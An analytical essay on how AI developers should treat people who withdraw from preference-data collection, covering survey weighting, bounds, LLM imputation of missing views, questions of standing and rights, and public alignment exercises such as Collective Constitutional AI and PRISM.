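Group A is 500 hospice nurses and group B is 500 hospital nurses. Value M is the belief that a chatbot should tell dying patients the truth even if they haven't asked. Half of group A and a tenth of group B hold M, so the true share of all the nurses is 30%. Half of A and a tenth of B then withdraw. Those who leave may be a typical mix of their group, or M-holders may be more likely to leave. In the last column of the table, 70% of the M-holders in A leave but only 30% of the other hospice nurses do.

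| | Before anyone leaves | Leavers typical of their group | M-holders in A leave more often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospice nurses who hold M | 250 of 500 | 125 of 250 | 75 of 250 |
| Hospital nurses who hold M | 50 of 500 | 45 of 450 | 45 of 450 |
| Overall share | 30% | 24.3% | 17.1% |
| Share after weighting | 30% | 30% | 20% |

Weighting means counting some people's answers more than others'. Its most common form is post-stratification, which restores each group to its known size. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025) applies it to people who label training data, with this formula:

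weight = group's share of the population / group's share of those who stayed

Hospice nurses make up 50% of the population but only 250 of the 700 who stayed, or 35.7%, so each gets a weight of 1.4. Each hospital nurse gets a weight of 0.78. If the leavers were typical of their groups, 125 M-holders remain among the hospice nurses and 45 among the hospital nurses. After weighting, they count as 175 and 35, which makes 210 out of 700, or 30% again.

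The company can make this correction without knowing anything about any particular person who left. It needs to know the size of each group in the population and which group each stayer belongs to, and it needs enough stayers in each group. If only five hospice nurses had stayed, each would count 90 times as much as a hospital nurse, and the overall result would move by ten points if one of them changed her mind.

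The company also has to choose which population the weighted sample should match. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) warns that weighting a sample of AI users to match all adults adds bias, because it shifts the sample toward the profile of people who don't use AI. That is right if the company wants to know what its users think. A chatbot's standards also affect people who never use it, but weighting users' answers can't show what those people think.

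To train a reward model on weighted ratings, the company would multiply the penalty for each comparison by the rater's weight. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) tested a similar method on ratings from 1,394 people, without a separate reward model. They trained one model on everyone's ratings, weighted toward the make-up of the American population. They trained another only on ratings from a panel of 145 people, drawn by lottery to match that population on seven traits, including age, religion and education. GPT-5.2 judged the models' answers by 75 principles from a public consultation of about 1,000 Americans. The weighted model beat an unweighted one 52% of the time, and the panel model beat it 62% of the time.

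Both methods give each rater the same influence when averaged over many lotteries, so part of the panel's larger lead may come from which 145 people were drawn. A panel drawn from existing raters also can't include anyone who has left.

### When people leave because of their views

If M-holders in A are more likely to leave, weighting raises the result from 17.1% to only 20%. Weighting gives hospice nurses their proper share of the total, but the ones who stayed are no longer typical of hospice nurses.

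The company can't discover this from its ratings. Suppose that only 150 of the 500 hospice nurses had held M, and that those who left had been typical. The same 700 ratings would remain, and 20% would be the correct answer. Statisticians call answers "missing at random" if their absence depends only on something recorded, such as a person's group, and "missing not at random" if it depends on the missing answer itself. Holtdirk, Ahnert and colleagues (2026) explain in *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models* that methods that rely only on the observed data can be biased when answers are missing not at random.

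Without further assumptions, the company can still calculate bounds, the lowest and highest shares that fit what it knows. Of the nurses who stayed, 120 hold M, so the true share is between 12% (120 out of 1,000), if none of the 300 leavers hold M, and 42%, if all of them do. The company only has to know how many people left, and the gap between the bounds always equals the share who left, here 30 percentage points.

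Official statistics rarely come with such a range. *Credible interval estimates for official statistics with survey nonresponse* (Manski, 2016) describes the standard practice as assuming that people who don't answer would have answered like similar people who do. If a pollster must publish one number and knows nothing about the missing people, Dominitz and Manski recommend the midpoint of the range, here 27%. That can be wrong by at most 15 points, while the weighted figure of 20% can be wrong by as many as 22.

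Between these extremes, a company could limit how far it thinks the leavers' views differ from those of the stayers in the same group.

| Largest difference allowed | Range for the true share |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| 10 points | 17% to 23% |
| 20 points | 14.5% to 26% |
| 40 points | 12% to 32% |
| No limit | 12% to 42% |

Among the hospice nurses who left, 70% hold M, compared with 30% of those who stayed. A company that assumed the two groups differed by at most 20 points would therefore have published a range that missed the true share. Publishing the whole table would be more honest than choosing one row, because readers could see how much the result depends on a guess about those who left.

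### Predicting the missing answers

A company that finds a 30-point range too wide could have a language model predict what each of the 300 leavers would have said. Filling in missing answers this way is called imputation. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025) proposes it for voting, using models that learn absent voters' preferences from past votes so that people who miss a round of a repeated decision keep a fair share of influence.

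*Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) tested the idea with more than 50,000 simulated voters in 363 scenarios of national elections and local budget votes. Wrong predictions could change the result much more under ordinary majority voting than under rules designed to be fairer to minorities. A company that trains its reward model on majority votes should therefore be especially wary of answers predicted for people who left.

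For the nurses, prediction alone does not improve on weighting. A model trained only on those who stayed might assign M to 30% of the leavers in A and 10% of those in B, giving the same 20% as weighting. If it instead assigns each leaver the most common answer in her group, none of them hold M and the result falls to 12%, the lowest figure consistent with the data. To do better, the model would need information about the leavers that isn't in the stayers' ratings.

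Language models do bring in outside knowledge, but they tend to understate how much people differ, and can make members of the same group too alike. *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025) found that for half of the survey questions, the views its method generated all reflected a single opinion, whatever the person's demographics. Training a model to be a good assistant may make this worse. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) uses the term "consensus collapse" for the way such training reduces the variety of a model's answers.

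Models can also make different groups look more alike than they are. In *Necessary for What?*, Wang, Shan and Ku (2026) gave eleven open models the demographic profiles of real survey respondents and eight of each person's earlier answers. The models missed 55% of the clear differences between groups, while an ordinary statistical model with the same information missed 19%. The typical difference the models simulated was about a fifth of its real size.

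The models reproduced differences in circumstances, such as savings, far better than differences in attitudes. Roman Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government isn't responsible for providing an adequate retirement income, but seven of the eleven models showed atheists saying it more often. Values are attitudes, so these results count against imputing them.

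By contrast, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), a report for the polling organisation Pew Research Center, found that simulated respondents exaggerate differences between groups and make some answers look nearly universal. The findings conflict partly because the methods differ. Pew took one answer from each simulated person, whereas Wang and colleagues used the probabilities the models gave to every answer. Wang and colleagues say that taking one answer can make a common attitude look nearly unanimous. The topic also matters. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) found that models shrink group differences on some topics and inflate them on others. Overall, the models were less accurate than giving every group the survey's average answer.

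Holtdirk and colleagues compared language models with older statistical methods for filling gaps in surveys, using more than five million imputed answers. The language models were at best competitive and used 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, so a company with a gap in its ratings has little reason to start with one. But when an answer's absence depended on the answer itself, even the main statistical method's 95% confidence intervals contained the correct value only 88% of the time.

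### Speaking for someone who refused

A more precise correction requires the company to know more about the people who withheld their data. The company needs only the number who left to put bounds on the result. To predict one nurse's answer, it needs her profile or her earlier ratings, which may be the data she withdrew.

Removing her name wouldn't hide her, either. In the data that Wang and colleagues used, four demographic facts and eight earlier answers were enough to single out 90% of the respondents. The researchers acknowledge that these people had consented to a survey and hadn't anticipated that their records would be passed to a language model.

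Better predictions wouldn't remove the objection. In Isaac Asimov's 1955 story "Franchise", retold by the polling newsletter Strength In Numbers, a computer interviews one citizen and infers how everyone else would vote. Even if every inference were correct, nobody would have voted. A nurse who missed a consultation because of a night shift might welcome a good guess at her answer. But if she refused because she didn't want the company to use her judgment, a good guess gives the company a substitute for what she withheld, which fails the fifth test of a meaningful refusal.

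Dong and Wang (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* that software has no standing to decide a person's gender, but that researchers can still use predicted genders in aggregate to reveal real discrimination. They would allow such predictions only when they help against discrimination in a way no other reasonable method could, and with as little harm as possible. By that standard, imputing refusers' values to check whether a model neglects hospice nurses might be defensible if nothing else would work. Imputing them to create training data looks much harder to defend, because the company would be building its product from opinions that people had declined to give.

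A company could reply that weighting avoids these problems because it uses no data from anyone who left, which is a good answer to a complaint about privacy. The weight of 1.4 comes from the nurses who stayed and from the number of hospice nurses in the population, which may be available from public statistics. The answer fails if the company works out the group sizes from profiles it promised to delete, or uses groups so small that they describe one person. Weighting also depends on people disclosing which group they belong to. Sana and colleagues set no quota for raters who answered "prefer not to say" about a trait, so those people were not guaranteed a proportional share of the panel.

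The reply is weaker against the complaint that the company is speaking for people who refused. Counting each remaining hospice nurse 1.4 times gives the same total as assigning the remaining nurses' average view to everyone who left. The weighting can also weaken a protest, because the group is counted at its full size however many members leave.

Still, neither point seems strong enough to rule out weighting. The company makes no prediction about any particular nurse, and the 250 hospice nurses who stayed have an interest in their profession keeping its share of influence. A nurse's refusal covers only her own data and doesn't determine how much her colleagues' answers count. The company should also publish the unweighted result and the number who left, so that a protest remains visible.

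### Asking again and counting refusals

A company could ask a new random sample instead of guessing what absent people think. Pew Research Center recruits for its surveys by drawing home addresses at random, so nobody can volunteer. This removes the bias in who gets an invitation but not in who accepts it. Pew Research Center (2026) reports a cumulative response rate of 3% for one such survey. With 97% of the answers missing, bounds calculated without assumptions about those answers would be 97 percentage points apart, so even careful pollsters depend on weighting.

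Their results can still be useful, presumably because most people who ignore an invitation do so for reasons unrelated to their views on the questions. This is less likely to be true of a survey about AI values, since some people will refuse it for the same reasons they refused to contribute to the training.

The company would learn more by surveying a small sample of the nurses who left. Of those 300 nurses, 180 hold M. If the company asked a random 60 of them and all replied, about 36 would say they hold M. The company would then estimate the overall share as 12% + 0.3 × 60% = 30%, with a typical error of less than two points. If only half replied, the bounds would still be about 15 points apart, half the original distance.

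Someone who won't let a company train on her ratings may still be willing to answer one question used only to calculate a statistic. The company should ask once, explain that it won't train on the answer, and accept it if she doesn't reply. Asking gives her another chance to refuse, which imputation does not.

The company can also treat a refusal as an answer. For the nurses, it would report that 12% hold M, 58% don't and 30% declined. Survey organisations already do something similar. When Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 Americans about AI, it counted people who chose "not sure" separately from those who skipped a question. Simulating respondents tends to remove this information. FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025) quotes a test in which models almost never answered "don't know", although about 3% of people did.

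Recording abstentions requires only a count and doesn't attribute an opinion to anyone. A reward model trained on pairs of answers can't use that count, but the company can use it to check whether a majority would survive if everyone who declined had disagreed. When 30% decline, an answer needs the support of more than 71% of those who stayed. The majority against M passes easily, with 83%. If only 60% of those who stayed preferred an answer, its true support could be anywhere from 42% to 72%, and the company couldn't claim that most people wanted it.

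By Simmons's conditions for silence, only people who had a real chance to answer belong in this count.

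## Deciding what is owed to people who left

A company that counts refusals knows how many people are missing from its data, but it still has to decide what it owes them. After the hospice nurse withdraws her essays, chats and ratings, her patients will still ask the chatbot about their illnesses, and she may one day ask it about her own.

Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, treats this as a question of standing, meaning whose ethical views a system takes into account. Designers have to decide who has standing before they collect any views, because the result of a vote on who may vote depends on who can already vote. For example, women in the United States first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them.

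People also have interests, the things that are good or bad for them whether or not they tell anyone. If the nurse withholds her opinion about honesty, she still has an interest in getting honest answers.

### Whether leaving forfeits influence

On one view, people who leave give up their influence, just as non-voters do. The company can then take a refusal at face value and doesn't have to guess what absent people think. This also seems fair to the people who stayed, who would otherwise share the decision with people who declined to make it.

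But people who don't vote lose only their say in that election. The government still has to protect them from burglars, and they can vote next time. The comparison therefore supports ignoring an absent nurse's opinion, but not ignoring what happens to her.

Opting out of training is also not much like casting a blank ballot. Voters can keep their lives private and still vote, but a chatbot user may have to let the company train on whole conversations to have any influence. Someone who switches off training to hide a diagnosis hasn't declined to say how chatbots should treat dying patients. It is fair for her to lose her influence only if the company has offered her another way to give an opinion, such as an anonymous questionnaire.

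### Whether everyone affected keeps a claim

The all-affected principle gives everyone affected by a decision a say in it. Baum's example is a self-driving car that learns to drive from its occupants, who may prefer speed, while everyone else has to live with the pollution. Baum cites a study in which a car's energy efficiency varied by 13% depending on how it was programmed. People who never use a chatbot are in a similar position when a relative follows its advice. In *Position: The Right to AI*, Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) argue that every affected person and community has a right to help govern AI systems, beyond the right to correct or contest what the systems produce.

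A standard argument for combining preferences points the same way. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, trace it to the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that people share the same beliefs, that their preferences and the AI system's follow the usual axioms of rational choice, and that the system prefers any outcome that everyone prefers. Its goal must then be a weighted sum:

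U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

Here U₁(x) is the value of outcome x to the first person, and w₁ is that person's weight. If leaving forfeits influence, everyone who left gets a weight of zero. But Harsanyi argued for equal weights by imagining a decision-maker who is equally likely to be any of the people concerned, which would include those who left. If 60 people who stayed each gain 1 from a change to the chatbot, and 40 who left each lose 2, the total is +60 when only those who stayed are counted, but −20 when everyone is counted equally.

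The company can't do this sum, because it doesn't know what the 40 stand to lose. The principle gives people a claim without giving the company a way to meet it. It also extends that claim to a very large number of people. Baum notes that about a quarter of the world's people are under 15, and that future generations could vastly outnumber everyone alive today.

The nurse isn't obliged to use her claim. She may also have a view that nobody asked her about. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, count the general public among the people who should help control AI. They list the decisions that people could share, starting with whether to build a system for a particular use at all. If the nurse thinks no chatbot should counsel dying patients, she can't express that by choosing between answers A and B.

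### Rights that no majority can remove

Some protections shouldn't depend on who took part. Suppose 90% of raters enjoy a chatbot that guesses which illnesses their neighbours have. A rule that guarantees minimum rights for everyone would forbid such guesses, regardless of how many people liked them or how many opponents had left.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) raises a similar concern about Collective Constitutional AI, in which researchers trained a model on principles chosen by members of the public. The paper describes the process as a kind of majority rule. Human rights documents offer a limit that neither the majority nor the company wrote, and Anthropic's earlier constitution for Claude drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

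A floor of rights still leaves most questions open. A chatbot can respect a dying patient's rights by telling the truth at once or by first asking how much the patient wants to know. Someone also has to decide which rights belong on the list. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Baum (a different Baum) and Slavkovik (2025) argue that combining people's views can't replace moral judgment and only moves it elsewhere, often out of sight. A list of rights also moves that judgment, though everyone can at least read the list.

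### Values that don't rest on preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the idea that a model's values should come from adding up preferences. They point out that RLHF raters usually judge whether an answer meets a standard, such as being helpful or harmless, rather than report what they would enjoy, so the ratings are evidence about what good assistance looks like. They argue that developers should instead align each system with norms that suit its role, that the people concerned have negotiated, and that the developers can justify to each of them.

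A rater is then more like a witness than a voter. If a witness leaves, the inquiry may lose something only she knew, but it still owes her as much. A company would still have to justify a flattering chatbot to the nurse who spends her days with misled families, even if she had stopped rating and every remaining rater liked it. People's preferences don't have to be weighted equally either. In some cases, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would allow a veto, for example for copyright holders whose work a majority wants to copy, or give all the weight to whoever objects most strongly.

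People who left aren't there to negotiate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that developers could use norms that people would hypothetically agree to. This is less presumptuous than predicting the nurse's vote, because it relies on reasons that anyone can examine. But if the company imagines the agreement, it also decides which objections are reasonable, so hypothetical agreement is a weak substitute for a real chance to object.

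The most defensible answer seems to combine parts of these positions. People who declined a fair chance to give their opinion on a decision can lose their influence over it, but they keep their basic rights, and the company still owes them a justification for standards that affect them.

### Changing the result by changing who counts

*Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) lists ways to bias a system that follows society's values. The most extreme is to kill the people who disagree. Milder methods include advertisements that discourage opponents from voting and messages that give them the wrong voting date. Designers can also misuse a defensible rule about who counts, by choosing it because they have worked out that it gives them the result they want.

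A company could also use a right to leave to influence its chatbot's values. Suppose it wants the chatbot to be reassuring rather than frank, and hospice nurses favor frankness more than hospital nurses do. It could send the hospice nurses a prominent warning about training with a one-click way to leave, and offer the hospital nurses a gift card for staying. Every nurse would have a free choice, and the hospice nurses would be better informed than most users are, but the company would still have chosen the result by influencing who left.

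This exposes a weakness in the idea that leaving forfeits everything. Baum suggests that one sign of a bad manipulation is that it leaves out people who have standing. But if only living people have standing, killing opponents passes this particular test, since the dead no longer count. Similarly, if only those who stay have standing, driving critics away doesn't count as distortion. To recognise the gift-card scheme as manipulation, the company needs a view of who ought to count that doesn't depend on who remains. It should also set the notices, payments and deadlines before it sees any ratings, and treat every group alike.

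### The free-rider objection

If people can leave and still enjoy a well-behaved chatbot, those who contribute may feel that they are doing everyone else's work. That complaint has some merit, because careful ratings take effort and there would be none if everybody left the task to others. Simmons grants that accepting a benefit can create an obligation of fairness.

But many of the people affected never accepted the benefit. A daughter whose father shows her a chatbot's advice about chemotherapy didn't choose to be affected by that chatbot. Its good behaviour mostly protects her from a risk that the company introduced. She is therefore no more a free rider than a factory's neighbours are when they breathe air that the factory has agreed not to pollute.

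Regular users of a free chatbot who withhold their data are in a weaker position, though they could answer a questionnaire instead of handing over private conversations. Even users who contribute nothing keep some claims, just as people who have never given blood still receive transfusions. A company could fairly reserve payment or a vote on new principles for people who take part, but not honest medical answers.

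### What public exercises have offered

For Collective Constitutional AI, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults through a survey company, matching the population on age, gender, income and geography. Participants proposed principles for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals, casting an average of 34 votes each. Only people who had read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family could join, because pilots without this filter had produced too much spam.

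The filter decided who got a say. Huang and colleagues expected it to introduce little bias because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, but the 42% who hadn't may also have to live with chatbots. For communities that know little about AI, the researchers themselves recommend more teaching beforehand, which seems better than screening people out.

The project's voting rule protected minorities more than a simple majority vote would. Software sorted participants into two groups by how they voted, then multiplied together the shares of the two groups that agreed with a statement. In effect, a statement needed a score of at least 0.723 to become a principle. Suppose 95 of 100 people in the larger group agree with a statement, and 35 of 50 in the smaller one. Overall support is 87%, but the score is 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.665, so the statement fails.

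If five of the 15 dissenters in the smaller group withdraw, agreement there rises to 35 out of 45 and the score to 0.739. The model then learns the principle the dissenters opposed, so the rule protects a minority only as long as its members stay.

The project's ethics statement covers privacy but doesn't mention withdrawal. The researchers identified participants only by a random number, so they would have needed that number, or some other proof, to find a person's votes. Even then, removing the votes after training would not have changed the model unless the researchers recalculated the scores and retrained it.

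The experiment also suggests that following people's principles differs from copying their opinions. Compared with a model trained on Anthropic's usual constitution, the public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. But its answers matched the opinions of every American political group slightly less well, apparently because it more often declined to give an opinion. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could reasonably cite this as support for their argument.

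PRISM, a public dataset of conversations and ratings, had clearer terms for leaving. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes how its 1,500 paid crowdworkers, born in 75 countries, could stop at any time and still be paid for the stages they had finished. They could also withdraw their data by email within 14 days. For later requests, Kirk and colleagues promise to remove a person's entries within 30 days of confirming their identity.

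A participant who withdrew from PRISM in the first two weeks could keep her ratings out of the public release. A later request changes only the official copy, because other developers may already have downloaded the data and trained on it. The researchers acknowledge that they couldn't give participants the power to change the models people use, so those who left gave up very little influence.

Community Alignment is larger than PRISM, with 233,319 comparisons by people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2025) balanced the samples by age, gender and ethnicity and released the dataset publicly, so a late withdrawal would have the same limited effect as with PRISM.

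Their separate survey of 15,000 people in the same countries shows that people can take part and still not have their preferences represented. Participants wanted widely different values in an answer, but the English answers of 21 models covered only 41% of those preferences. When researchers sampled four answers in the usual way, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time. A religious participant who sees four secular answers has to choose one of them or skip the question.

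Asking a single model to write four answers with diverse values raised that figure to 60%. A company could use this method on behalf of people who left, without using their data. The options would then include answers those people might have wanted, though only people who stayed could choose them.

In 2025, OpenAI used public input to revise a document, the Model Spec, rather than a dataset. The company asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave, compared their views with the Spec, and changed parts of the text. Someone who withdrew before the comparison might have changed which disagreements OpenAI noticed. If she withdrew after the revision, removing her answers wouldn't change the wording unless staff reopened the decision.

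In all four cases, the organisers decided what to do with the contributions. Mushkani and colleagues warn that participation becomes tokenistic when people have no real power over the decision. Huang and colleagues told participants that they would "play a part in the decision-making processes at a leading AI lab", which overstated their role in voting on principles for an experimental model. People who refuse such invitations probably give up less influence than the invitations suggest.

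### Comparing the design choices

| Design choice | Position it mainly serves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-in | Leaving forfeits influence | Those who agree may be few and unusual |
| Expiry and renewal of consent | Leaving forfeits influence, but only for a time | Busy people drop out along with objectors |
| Random selection | Everyone affected keeps a claim | Many of those invited may decline |
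| Delegates for the absent | Everyone affected keeps a claim; with a veto, also the floor of rights | Absent people can't easily dismiss a bad delegate |
| Personal settings | Values needn't rest on aggregated preferences | They don't change anyone else's chatbot |

Opt-in makes forfeiture fairer, because nobody contributes through inattention. Consent that expires gives people a regular chance to reconsider, but it can also change the result by accident. Suppose 500 raters favour frank answers and 500 favour gentle ones, and their consent lapses after two years. If 70% of the first group and 50% of the second renew it, the share of remaining raters who favour frankness rises from 50% to 58%, although nobody has objected or changed their mind. The company should therefore send reminders and count lapses separately from refusals.

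Random selection serves the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it, only if the company draws names from the whole population. A lottery among existing users leaves out people who are affected without using the chatbot, such as a daughter who reads the advice it gave her father.

For people who can't or won't take part, Bachmann and colleagues suggest that advocacy groups, other civil society organisations or regulators could represent the wider public. A patients' group could argue that a proposed rule would harm people who stayed away, without claiming to know how each of them would have voted. This avoids much of the difficulty of predicting missing answers. But the nurse may not want that group to speak for her, so the company should let her choose another delegate or have none. Delegates also seem better suited to blocking violations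 of rights than to casting extra votes. If they voted for everyone who refused, refusing would no longer reduce anyone's influence, and those who took part could fairly complain.

### Personal settings as a partial exit

Some disagreements don't need a collective answer. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed what PRISM's 1,500 participants wrote about how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness was requested by 49%, and no other value was mentioned by as many as a quarter. Even those who wanted truthfulness meant different things by it, such as cited sources, expert opinion or a willingness to report unpopular views. The percentages are approximate because two people coding the same answers agreed only moderately.

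Many participants also distinguished between what a model should do by default and what it should do on request. That distinction is lost when people only choose between two answers, but personal settings can put it into practice. The nurse could ask for frank answers about prognosis while another user asks for gentle ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly don't think much is lost if people run systems with different goals, as long as the systems do little harm to others.

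Settings let people opt out of the shared standard while still using the service, and they lower the stakes of any collective decision. They still need limits, which Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale discuss as "personalisation within bounds". A user may choose the chatbot's tone but shouldn't be able to make it guess a neighbour's diagnosis, a limit the floor of rights would set.

A setting can also reveal the preference someone wanted to withhold. If the nurse tells the chatbot how she wants it to discuss death, the company learns her view unless it stores the instruction only on her device. The company should at least promise not to train on her settings or infer anything else from them. It also has to choose the default carefully, because most people will never change it.

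A good setting may be enough for someone who objects only to how a chatbot treats her, but it doesn't address the nurse's concern, which was about other people's chatbots.
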